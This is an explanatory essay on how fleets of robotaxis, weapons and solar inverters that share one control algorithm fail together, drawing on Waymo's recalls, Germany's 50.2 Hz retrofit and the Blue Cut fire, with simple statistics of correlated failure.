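# How Fleets of Autonomous Machines Fail When They Share One Control Algorithm

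## Fleets that run on one controller

A fleet is a large group of machines, of one or a few types, that share an operator or a set of rules. Driverless taxis (robotaxis), delivery drones, warehouse robots and the inverters that feed solar power into the electricity grid all work in fleets. A hundred cars that run the same driving program can fail together, because a situation that the program handles badly in one car is likely to cause the same failure in every car that encounters it. Human taxi drivers seldom fail together, because their mistakes have separate causes, such as one driver's tiredness on Monday or another's misjudgment of a gap on Thursday.

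On 18 May 2026, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes under construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. They belonged to Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo described the incidents in a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, titled *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The filing covers 3,871 cars and lists all of them as having the defect, including the 3,864 that were not involved that day.

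When one cause makes several machines or components fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Human drivers can fail this way too, as when black ice sends a dozen cars off the same bend. But that cause is in the road, and the drivers reach it at different speeds and with different habits. In a fleet, the cause can be inside the machines, which carry it to every city they serve.

### What the machines share

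The shared controller is the software, learned model or fixed rule that decides the actions of every machine in a fleet. The machines themselves may look quite different. Pony AI, a Chinese robotaxi company, runs its seventh-generation robotaxis in three models, which it developed with the carmakers BAIC, GAC and Toyota. The shared backend is the servers, maps, networks and accounts on which all the machines depend while they work. Behind both stand documents, data and people that no machine carries on board, and these can tie failures together as well. The main layers are these:

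- The specification is the written account of what a machine must do, and a gap in it reappears in every version that engineers build from it. A requirement to obey a police officer's hand signals may not cover the moment when traffic hides the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash of this sort on 8 May 2026: a Waymo car stopped for an officer, cross-traffic blocked the view, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle.
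- Training data are the recorded and simulated examples from which a learned model acquires its behaviour. Every model trained on the same examples is likely to cope badly with whatever they lack. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) links this weakness to an accident in Chongqing in August 2025, when a robotaxi of the Chinese company Baidu passed barriers and warning signs and dropped into a construction pit.
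- The learned model is the network of numerical weights that training produces. Identical copies give the same wrong answer to the same image.
- Rules are the priorities and limits that engineers set by hand, and a wrong priority applies in every car at once.
- A map with a wrong or missing entry misleads every car that drives the street in question. Waymo's recall of June 2024, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), covered an outdated map as well as outdated software.
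- Servers can strand any machine that cannot work without them, which is one possible reading of the "system malfunction" that halted more than 100 Baidu cars in Wuhan in the spring of 2026. Central routing can also send many cars to one spot. In BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, a dozen or more Waymo cars pile up in one cul-de-sac after residents put up a traffic-calming sign, though BGR does not establish why so many had come there.
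- The update channel delivers new software, and with it new flaws. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* ties Waymo's failure to wait for stopped school buses to the software released from 20 August 2025 until a new release replaced it on 5 November, eleven weeks later.
- Support staff form a single pool, so a burst of requests from some cars delays the answers to all the others, as happened in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

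Replacing one layer of a control system still leaves machines with the other layers in common. Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 because they might slow for a flooded lane on a fast road without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) listed both the fifth and sixth generations of the company's driving system, so the newer generation's mistakes were not independent of the older one's.

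### One decision, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi on a freeway approaches a lane that a road crew has closed with cones. Its software usually works through the steps below in order, though companies divide the work differently and some use one learned network for several steps.

The car first records the cones, signs and traffic with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). These recordings are unique to that car because no other car has the same position, the same truck in front or the same dirt on the lens. But every car in the fleet uses the same model to turn its recordings into labelled objects, and checks the lanes against the same map.

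The next step is planning, in which the software predicts how nearby vehicles will move, generates several possible paths and scores each one for safety, legality and progress. Every car uses the same scoring. Waymo traced its construction-zone failures to these first two steps. In some cases the software did not recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Some incidents may have involved both.

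The software then compares a measure of certainty with a threshold, which is again identical across the fleet. If the certainty is below the threshold, the car slows down, takes a more cautious path or requests help. Otherwise it drives on. A confusing scene can therefore cause every car that encounters it to fall below the threshold. An error made with high certainty is harder to catch, because no car requests help if the model confidently classes a closed lane as open. Part of Waymo's remedy acts at about this point, since the new software reduces speed when it detects that the car *may* be in a construction zone.

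A machine's request goes to remote assistants, who work in a distant centre and answer its questions or suggest a path, usually without steering it. Two assistants who look at the same pictures may answer differently, so the fleet is not uniform in this respect, but the assistants share one queue.

If the car receives no usable answer, or has no safe way to continue, it makes a fallback stop, either pulling over or halting in its lane. Regulators call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. Every car follows the same rule for stopping, but the danger depends on where it stops. A halt that causes no trouble on a side street traps passengers between two streams of traffic in the middle lane of a ring road. Apart from chance differences in the hardware, only the surroundings and the person who answers the request vary from one car to the next.

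### Why operators choose uniformity

With all these ties, one might expect operators to spread their risk over several controllers. They have good reasons not to.

A correction to a shared controller reaches every machine. Waymo began installing its construction-zone remedy on 16 June 2026, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had it. Waymo owns all the cars, so it had no dealers or private owners to notify. Changing a habit in 3,871 human drivers would take longer than two weeks.

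A correction that reaches every car quickly may still fail. Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo's cars again drove into closed freeway lanes at least eight times, by Wilkins's count from a later recall notice (*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026). The company updated its software on 6 November, and within days three more cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones. The California Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving across the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. According to the same article, most of the school-bus violations under federal investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Because every car in a uniform fleet receives the same inadequate fix, the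 operator may have to withdraw the service everywhere.

A fleet that runs on one controller also pools its experience. An odd junction that one car meets in Phoenix can become a test case for the software in Miami. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, which covers 30 cities, had driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres by 31 October 2026, far more than any human driver could. Pony AI's management claims that its training method, in which the driving software practises in simulation and improves from the results, carries over between its robotaxis and its trucks. If so, both kinds of vehicle benefit from the same lessons, but both could also inherit the simulation's blind spots.

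The third reason is testing. An operator with one version of the software can put all of its simulations, track tests and road miles into that version, and a regulator has one safety case to examine. Serious crashes are rare, so showing that a system has fewer of them than human drivers takes a very large number of miles. Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. If those miles had been divided evenly among ten independently built controllers, each would have had 27 million, and the evidence for any one of them would be far weaker. The argument is limited because the software changes with each release and the older miles were driven on older versions, but it still explains why a company would rather fit one controller to more cars than develop a second. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) announced a factory in Arizona that would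 equip thousands of Jaguar cars with the company's "generalizable Waymo Driver".

### How large the fleets are

Waymo's recalls give a rough count of its fleet, because the company has to state how many cars each flaw affects. The June 2024 recall covered 672 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) listed 1,212 in May 2025, again with the defect in 100% of them. The July 2026 filing listed 3,871 cars, excluding those that could not drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. AutoSpies, which is not a strong source, gives 4,488 cars for each, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Wilkins has a matching figure of more than 4,400.

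Bloomberg estimated on 1 September 2026 that more than 1,200 of these cars were in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and about 100 in Dallas (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Waymo aims to expand its fleet to 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a report by the news site Semafor (cited in Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

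In China, Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its unaudited third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Reports differ on the size of Baidu's fleet. In April 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* put it at more than 1,000 cars in all, with hundreds of them in Wuhan, whereas The Next Web put more than 1,000 in Wuhan alone. This discrepancy affects estimates of what share of a local fleet one fault can stop.

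### The average and the worst case

Two numbers describe how safe a fleet is. One is the average failure rate of a machine, such as crashes per million miles, and the other is the largest number of machines that can fail together. One car breaking down every day for a thousand days gives the same average as a thousand cars breaking down on a single day and none on the other 999. A city with one tow truck can cope with one breakdown a day but not with a thousand at once.

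The published figures suggest that robotaxis are safer on average than human drivers, although most of the figures come from the operators. Waymo estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries over its 270 million miles, and it claims 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Insurance premiums are a partial outside check, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. Pony AI reports that insuring one of its seventh-generation cars costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. This also favours robotaxis, although the company is describing its own contract.

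Crash rates and premiums capture little of what happens when many cars simply stop. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. As they tried to leave, Waymo's cars blocked intersections and delayed some people for over three hours, according to New York Times reporting cited in Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. A car standing still in an intersection adds nothing to the count of serious injuries and may even improve the average, but it delays everyone behind it, including ambulance crews. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found lower risk on many of the counts where human drivers do badly, but also new disruptions that city agencies and emergency services were struggling to handle. After the Wuhan stoppage, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science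 and technology policy at University College London, told the BBC that driverless cars may be safer on average but can "still go wrong in completely new ways".

How many machines can fail together depends on which layer is at fault. A mistake in the map of one district affects the cars that drive there. A fault in the service for one city could stop all of that city's cars, more than 1,200 in San Francisco. A flaw in the driving software is present in the entire fleet but causes trouble only in certain circumstances, so usually far fewer cars fail than have the flaw. The worst day in Waymo's July filing involved seven cars. But the number that could fail together grows with the fleet. If Waymo reached 20,000 cars on one controller, its crash rate per mile might be no higher than it is now, while a single flaw would be present in more than four times as many cars.

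## How one flaw becomes many failures

A latent defect is a flaw in every copy of a program that shows only in a particular situation. It can make many machines fail only if they run the same software, encounter the same kind of situation, and respond with the same wrong action. The machines don't need to be in contact with one another, and the failures can be weeks and a thousand miles apart.

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights to let children on or off. Waymo's software had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo told NHTSA that this rule caused no trouble with school buses until the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that change, the software could calculate that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car then drove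 on to clear the road. Every car that received the release had this flaw.

Flaws of this kind are hard to keep out of large programs. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre, a military analyst at the Center for a New American Security, cites industry estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. Even at the lowest of these rates, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines would contain about 2,000 errors. Scharre also describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Normally, if one aircraft broke down, the other seven could continue, but all eight ran the same software and crossed the same line. The story comes from a retired general's remarks on CNN, so it is weaker evidence than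 an accident report.

### The same average with a wider spread

An example with invented figures shows how much it matters whether machines fail together. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 machines, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in any given hour.

Give each machine a score of 1 if it fails during the hour and 0 if it does not. The variance of a score, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of failure. The variance of the fleet's total is the sum of n such terms, one per machine, plus a further ρp(1 − p) for every ordered pair of machines, where ρ is the failure correlation. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the number of failed machines has

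variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The mean is np, which does not contain ρ at all. The fleet has one failure an hour on average however strongly the machines are tied together. But the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and measures the typical distance from the mean, changes a great deal:

| Failure correlation ρ | Mean failures per hour | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
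| 0 | 1 | about 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | about 10 |
| 1 | 1 | about 32 |

When ρ is 0, ten or more machines fail in the same hour only about once in a thousand years. When ρ is 1, all 1,000 fail in the same hour about once every six weeks, and none fail in between. Over a month, the independent fleet would have about 720 failures, while the fully correlated fleet would have an almost even chance of having none, so someone who watched both for a month might well prefer the correlated one.

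Engineers who assess backup equipment, such as the spare pumps in a nuclear power station, often use a simpler description called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each machine's failures comes from a common cause that strikes every machine at once, and that the rest are independent. If β is 10% in the invented fleet, the common cause has a 0.0001 chance of striking in any hour. The fleet then averages 0.9 independent failures an hour and one fleet-wide failure about every 10,000 hours, or 14 months. When failures are rare, β and ρ are nearly equal, so this fleet belongs in the middle row of the table.

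A fleet can have the same mean failure rate and the same ρ without ever failing all at once. If some local condition makes about 100 machines fail about once in 100 hours, the mean is still one failure an hour and ρ is still 0.1. But the city now has 100 stranded machines about every four days, instead of the 1,000 every 14 months it had with the beta-factor fleet. An emergency planner would prepare quite differently for the two. A latent defect in driving software usually resembles the local case, because it affects only the machines that meet the situation that triggers it. A failure of the shared backend is closer to the beta-factor model.

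### Why pooled test miles can mislead

Correlation also weakens the evidence that a fleet is safe. An operator can estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the number of machines it observed, and more machines normally make the estimate more precise. If their failures are correlated, the estimate is only as precise as one from a smaller number of independent machines:

effective sample = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

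With 1,000 machines and a correlation ρ of 0.1, the effective sample is about 10. It would still be about 10 with 4,000 machines, because it can never exceed 1/ρ. If 1,000 independent machines ran for an hour without a failure, a statistician could be 95% confident that each machine's hourly chance of failure was below about 0.3%. With only 10 independent machines, that limit would be about 26%. Treating the effective sample as an ordinary sample is a rough method, but it shows the scale of the lost information.

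Cars in one city have much the same weather, road markings, school calendar and road crews. The thousandth hour of driving in Phoenix on a dry Tuesday therefore adds little information to the first, while an hour in an Atlanta thunderstorm may add much more. Situations that never arise during the test are a worse problem, and the formula does not cover them. A fleet that has never driven on a flooded road will have no recorded flood failures, whatever the value of ρ.

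Government Technology reports that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025. The school-bus flaw was introduced in the August release, so those miles could not have revealed it. The new software did not go into broad use until mid-September. The earliest incident that Waymo later traced to the flaw happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had folded away its stop arm.

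Pooled miles are much better evidence about ordinary crashes, which happen in such varied circumstances that they are probably almost uncorrelated, and which a large fleet soon has enough of to estimate a rate. An analysis of federal data, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. Although a falling crash rate is good evidence that the average is improving, it is poor evidence about a rare situation that the whole fleet would handle badly.

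### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls are examples of copied flaws in a working fleet. A recall here is a formal report of a safety defect, and it seldom requires a workshop visit. The recall Waymo filed with NHTSA in May 2025 covered software that predated a November 2024 release. The table lists the five recalls that followed. The first three rows come from Waymo's filings, and the two from November 2026 come from The Straits Times and from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

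| Flaw | Filed | Cars | Incidents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on past stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | New software, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Slowing without stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | One car, on 20 April | Limits on where and when cars drive, from 20 April; final remedy in development |
| Driving into freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Six in Phoenix in April, seven in the Bay Area on 18 May | New software, 16–29 June |
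| Driving in closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Repeated entries, no collisions | In development |
| Failing to stay stopped for an officer directing traffic | November 2026 | 4,488 | One collision | Update completed 6 November |

The school-bus fix changed the software's priorities so that a car stays still for a flashing school bus even if the car seems to be in the way. Waymo believed that the change made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations in November. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, which Waymo finished installing on 17 November, but that cannot explain the violations in the following months. By May 2026 the district had documented at least 24 violations in the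 school year, according to Auto Connected Car News' *When a Waymos Dives into a Creek All Robotaxis Get Recalled*.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked in 2,895 cars. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is some evidence that the remedy worked, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police can issue a citation only if a person or a camera records the violation.

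The later violations need not all come from the original flaw. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes one that followed a human error in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, the first vehicle to do so. It asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a human agent in Michigan wrongly answered no. The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

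Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Human errors can evidently cluster too, perhaps because drivers copy the car in front or because a wide road makes the bus easy to overlook. But how five drivers behave on one street in Austin has no bearing on how drivers in Atlanta will behave.

The flood recall began with a single car. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. Auto Connected Car News reports that the water swept it into Salado Creek. The sensors had worked, but the rule for how to respond was wrong. Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. NHTSA told the company to amend its filing, which did not yet describe a final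 remedy.

On 20 May another empty car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta, and by the next day Waymo had suspended service there and in four Texas cities. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* blames a failed software patch, but Waymo's filing describes only operating limits and map changes, so the car was probably still running software with the original flaw. The limits applied to faster roads, so they may not have covered that street. The incident is therefore stronger evidence against these interim measures than against any software repair.

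Waymo's construction-zone failures came back after each of two fixes. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps for planned roadworks. Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it had improved their response to closures. In May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones. Waymo withdrew from freeways again, replaced the software and resumed service from 25 June, but by October its cars were again entering closed lanes.

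California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways on 11 November, noting that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrective actions that followed May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, which summarises the recall notice, reports that three cars entered closed lanes within days of a software update on 6 November. But a department spokesman dated the three-car incident to 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. If both accounts describe the same event and the spokesman was right, the incident happened before the update and is not evidence against it, though it would still be evidence against the June remedy.

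These filings are also the best evidence that a copied flaw makes failures cluster. Of the 13 dated entries in Waymo's construction-zone filing, 12 happened on just two days, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Independent errors would hardly ever cluster so tightly. A copied flaw would explain the pattern, but a badly marked closure might have contributed, and it might have misled human drivers too. Waymo does not state how many of its cars encountered the same closures and stayed out, so nobody outside the company can calculate ρ or β for its fleet.

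### One repair for every copy

The best counterargument is that one update can repair every copy. Waymo could plan to correct the flood flaw without sending any cars to a service centre, according to Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix* (2026). The school-bus update reached 3,067 cars in 12 days.

An operator can act even faster by keeping its cars away from the situation. Waymo's flood limits took effect on the day of the accident, and its freeway cars were under new restrictions soon after the seven entries of 18 May. This is a safety advantage of uniform control, since no city can keep all its human drivers off flood-prone roads by changing a map, but passengers lose service as a result.

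Delivery, however, is the quick part of a repair. Auto Connected Car News notes that engineers must first work out what the software missed, write a rule that handles it in many different conditions, and check that the rule causes no new failures. According to the school-bus filing, Waymo took 38 days from the first known incident to decide to issue a special update, then about a third of that time to install it. The flaw had reached the cars through an earlier update, which is one reason to release new software in stages.

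A repair seems more likely to hold when the flaw is narrow. A wrong order of priorities at a school bus is a fairly specific error, but freeway lane closures vary, with signs on a ramp in one city and a row of cones beside moving traffic in another, so a fix that handles the known examples may miss the next one. The recalls fit this explanation, though Waymo has not published enough about the later incidents to confirm it.

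### Hazard, time and numbers

Scharre's argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, centers on how much harm a copied flaw can do before the repair arrives. He starts with the hazard of a single mistake, which is greater for a weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs than for one with a taser, and greater for a driverless car on a crowded street than on a closed track.

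Scharre also considers the time between the start of a failure and its correction, which depends on the human operator's role. Some machines stop after each task and wait for approval, so a person can refuse the next step. Others carry on unless a supervisor intervenes, and the supervisor needs time to notice the problem, understand it and act. With a fully autonomous machine, nobody can intervene before the task is over. The operator may learn of a failure only after it has happened, so Scharre claims only that a person can keep it from being repeated.

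Hazard and time together determine what Scharre calls damage potential, the amount of harm one machine could do before someone corrects it. For a weapon, this also depends on how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. A software flaw in one weapon is probably present in all others of its type, so a military has to consider the "aggregate damage potential" of every such weapon operating at the same time. Scharre most fears mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

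Scharre gives no formula, but his argument implies roughly that a flaw's potential harm is the harm per mistake, times the mistakes per machine in an hour, times the hours until correction, times the number of machines. A growing fleet therefore needs faster correction to keep the potential harm the same. If Waymo expands from 3,871 cars to the 20,000 it is aiming for, it would have to find and remove a flaw about five times as fast.

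To work out how many failures a flaw is likely to cause, someone must know how many machines have it, and outsiders may not. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, after media reports, it estimated in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that 2,000 cars were involved. Waymo's filing two months later listed 3,067.

Scharre relies mostly on reasoning. He wrote when autonomous weapons, by his own account, generally did not exist, and his main example of identical machines failing together is the story of the F-22s. Waymo's recalls have since provided firm evidence for his premise that one flaw is present in every copy, but not for the claim that the result is catastrophic. Thousands of cars had the school-bus flaw for about two months while driving around children, which led to 12 citations and no collisions. Aggregate damage potential is an upper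 limit, reached only if every machine meets the triggering situation before anyone can respond. Ordinary traffic seldom causes this, though an enemy who has discovered the flaw might cause it deliberately.

The argument that one update can repair every copy is also weaker in war. Waymo could restrict its cars within hours because it was in contact with them. Scharre expects that fully autonomous weapons would often operate without communications. An operator who discovered a flaw could then correct the weapons still at the base but could not recall the ones already on their way.

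## How identical rules make separate machines move together

Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone failures came from mistakes in the software. Machines can also fail together when each one works as its designers intended. Each takes an action that would be sensible if it acted alone, but when thousands do so at the same moment, they change the conditions they are reacting to. Engineers can't find this problem by testing one machine by itself, because it arises only when many machines act at once.

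### Two roads and one traffic report

Suppose 1,000 cars cross a city in each round of traffic, each taking either the north road or the south road. A road with x cars on it takes 10 + x/100 minutes. If the cars split evenly, every trip takes 15 minutes. If they all take the same road, every trip takes 20 minutes, although a single car on the empty road would need about 10.

Every car now takes the road that was faster in the previous round, according to a shared traffic report. If 510 cars take the north road and 490 the south, the report shows 15.1 minutes against 14.9. In the next round all 1,000 cars go south and need 20 minutes. The next report shows an empty north road, so they all go north and need 20 minutes again. The advice would have been right for any one car that followed it alone, but as long as all the cars follow it, they swing back and forth and every trip takes a third longer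 than with an even split.

Whether the rule does harm depends on how many cars follow it. With 550 cars on the north road and 450 on the south, the north road is one minute slower. Moving 50 cars makes the roads equal. Moving 100 makes the south road one minute slower than the north, and moving more than 100 widens the original gap. A navigation rule that helped when 50 cars used it can therefore cause jams once the fleet grows to several hundred, even if nobody has changed the software.

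A little randomness removes most of the swing. Suppose each car on the slower road has a 10% chance of switching in each round. If all 1,000 cars start on one road, about 900 remain after the first round, 810 after the second, and fewer than 500 after the seventh. The other road is then slower, so cars begin to switch back. Let s be the larger share once the pattern settles. A tenth of those cars leave, so 0.9s stay and the other road now has 1 − 0.9s. The pattern repeats when 1 − 0.9s = s, which gives s = 1/1.9, or about 53%. From then on, each road's share alternates between roughly 53% and 47%, and trips take between 14.7 and 15.3 minutes.

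A smaller chance of switching gives a more even split but takes longer to clear a jam:

| Chance of switching per round | Rounds until the crowded road has fewer than half the cars | Larger share after settling | Minutes on the slower road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 20.0 |
| 20% | 4 | 56% | 15.6 |
| 10% | 7 | 53% | 15.3 |
| 1% | 69 | 50.3% | 15.0 |

A single operator could do better than any of these rules. If its servers assigned 500 cars to each road, every trip would take 15 minutes from the first round, a split that 1,000 unconnected human drivers could not arrange. The jams come from a controller that picks each car's route without accounting for its other copies. But assignment depends on the servers, and it can't direct the cars of a rival company that reads the same traffic report.

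Real cities have more than two roads, and some drivers ignore advice. Electricity grids provide better evidence, because engineers know many of the machines' settings and can measure what the machines do.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz rule

The alternating current in Europe's grid completes about 50 cycles a second, a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). When power stations supply more electricity than customers use, the frequency rises, and when they supply less, it falls. Apart from brief local differences, the frequency is the same from Portugal to Poland. An inverter, which converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current, can therefore detect a continental surplus from its own connection to the grid, without a command from a central computer. Every other inverter detects it at practically the same moment.

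Until April 2011, German rules required generators on the low-voltage network, including solar systems on roofs and barns, to disconnect when the frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes this as a safety measure. If part of a local network loses its connection to the main grid, solar panels can keep the wires live and endanger people. An abnormal frequency is one sign of a lost connection. Disconnecting also helps correct a surplus of power, as long as only a few systems do it. *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011), from VDE/FNN, the German engineering body that writes the rules, points out that they dated from a time when small generators mattered little to the grid.

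Solar power then grew until the rule became dangerous. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), cites a study in which about 9 gigawatts (GW) of solar power, the output of 9 to 13 large power stations, would shut down at 50.2 Hz on a sunny day. The European grid's reserve could cover a loss of at most 3 GW, so the inverters' response to a small surplus could have created a shortage far larger than the grid was built to handle.

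ENTSO-E simulated the sequence on a computer model that it had checked against field measurements. In one run, demand was low and the frequency was already at 50.1 Hz when 2 GW of consumption disappeared, as might happen if an undersea cable exporting power to Britain failed. The frequency rose to 50.2 Hz, and about 6.3 GW of small generators disconnected. This turned the surplus into a shortage, so the frequency fell. It crossed other cut-off settings at 49.8, 49.7 and 49.6 Hz, which removed a further 0.7 GW, and at 49.5 Hz the grid lost more than 5 GW of additional generation. Less than a minute after the initial loss of consumption, automatic equipment had to cut off customers to save the rest of the grid.

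That run assumed that Germany and Italy had already corrected most of their older systems. ENTSO-E found that without the corrections, the frequency could have fallen so fast on a sunny day that the first round of cutting off customers would not have prevented a collapse. It recommended that no more than 4.5 GW of actual output across the continent disconnect at 50.2 Hz.

Europe never had this blackout. VDE/FNN noted in 2011 that the frequency had not reached 50.2 Hz in normal operation and considered it unlikely that it would. But at midday on 4 May 2012 the frequency settled near 50.1 Hz without any fault, and ENTSO-E estimated that losing 2 GW of consumption would typically raise it by another 0.1 Hz.

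Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018) estimated a lower remaining danger in a later analysis for the economics ministry, *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*. They simulated the loss of a 2 GW export cable in every hour of a year, starting from 50.1 Hz. The frequency passed 50.2 Hz in almost 400 hours, all at night, when solar panels produce nothing, and at most 0.65 GW disconnected. The cascade returned when they manually combined low demand with strong sunshine, which seldom occur together.

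### Changing hundreds of thousands of inverters

The obvious fix was to make inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, and Germany adopted this for new systems in 2011. Older systems were harder to change. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) reported that about 315,000 of them needed work and estimated that this would take around three years and cost €65 million to €175 million. A technician would have to visit most of them, because usually only the larger systems allowed remote maintenance.

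The government made the work compulsory in July 2012, with deadlines from August 2013 for the largest systems to December 2014 for the smallest. Home systems of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt. The programme fell behind because it involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). Döring and colleagues found that the work on the 50.2 Hz settings was complete by the end of 2018. The whole solar programme, including systems at higher voltages, covered about 500,000 installations with a capacity of 14.5 GW.

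Germany's inverters could all react at the same time, but unlike Waymo's cars, they had no shared update channel, so technicians had to correct them one by one.

The frequency rules also caused trouble when the frequency dropped too low. A fall to 49.5 Hz would disconnect another 27 GW of generating capacity, including wind farms and biomass plants, according to BMWi. In this case, even one plant disconnecting is unhelpful, because it removes power during a shortage. The government extended the retrofit to about 21,000 of these plants in 2015.

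### The Blue Cut fire

A loss of this kind happened in California on 16 August 2016, when a wildfire called the Blue Cut fire reached a group of major power lines in the Cajon Pass, north-east of Los Angeles. At 11:45 the fire caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt line. Protective equipment cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as it should. Solar plants over a wide area still cut their output by 1,178 megawatts (MW), although the fault had not disconnected any of them from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the continent's reliability standards, reconstructs the event in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

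About 700 MW of the loss occurred because inverters miscalculated the grid's frequency. North American grids run at 60 Hz, and an inverter estimates the frequency from the timing of the voltage wave. A short circuit makes the wave jump and distorts its shape, which can look like a sudden change of frequency if the inverter measures over too short a time. The affected inverters calculated a frequency below 57 Hz and disconnected within 10 milliseconds, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. When manufacturers replayed the recorded wave into their inverters, one model gave a reading far below the true value.

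The setting came from a table in a NERC standard, which listed an "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz or below. Manufacturers took this to mean that an inverter *must* disconnect at that point, so engineers gave many separate plants the same instantaneous response. NERC recommended clarifying that an inverter *may* disconnect at that point if its equipment needs protection.

Another 450 MW or so was lost when inverters correctly detected that the voltage had dropped below 90% of its normal level. They paused their output, as their settings required, then took about two minutes to return to full power. About 100 MW more disconnected because of excess current, which the manufacturers had not yet explained.

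Blue Cut is therefore a mixed case. Some inverters misread the grid's frequency because of a copied flaw, much like those in Waymo's cars, while others paused at low voltage as intended. Both groups reacted within a fraction of a second to the same disturbance, which the grid carried to all the plants at once. Robotaxis with a copied flaw, by contrast, usually encounter the situation that triggers it at different times.

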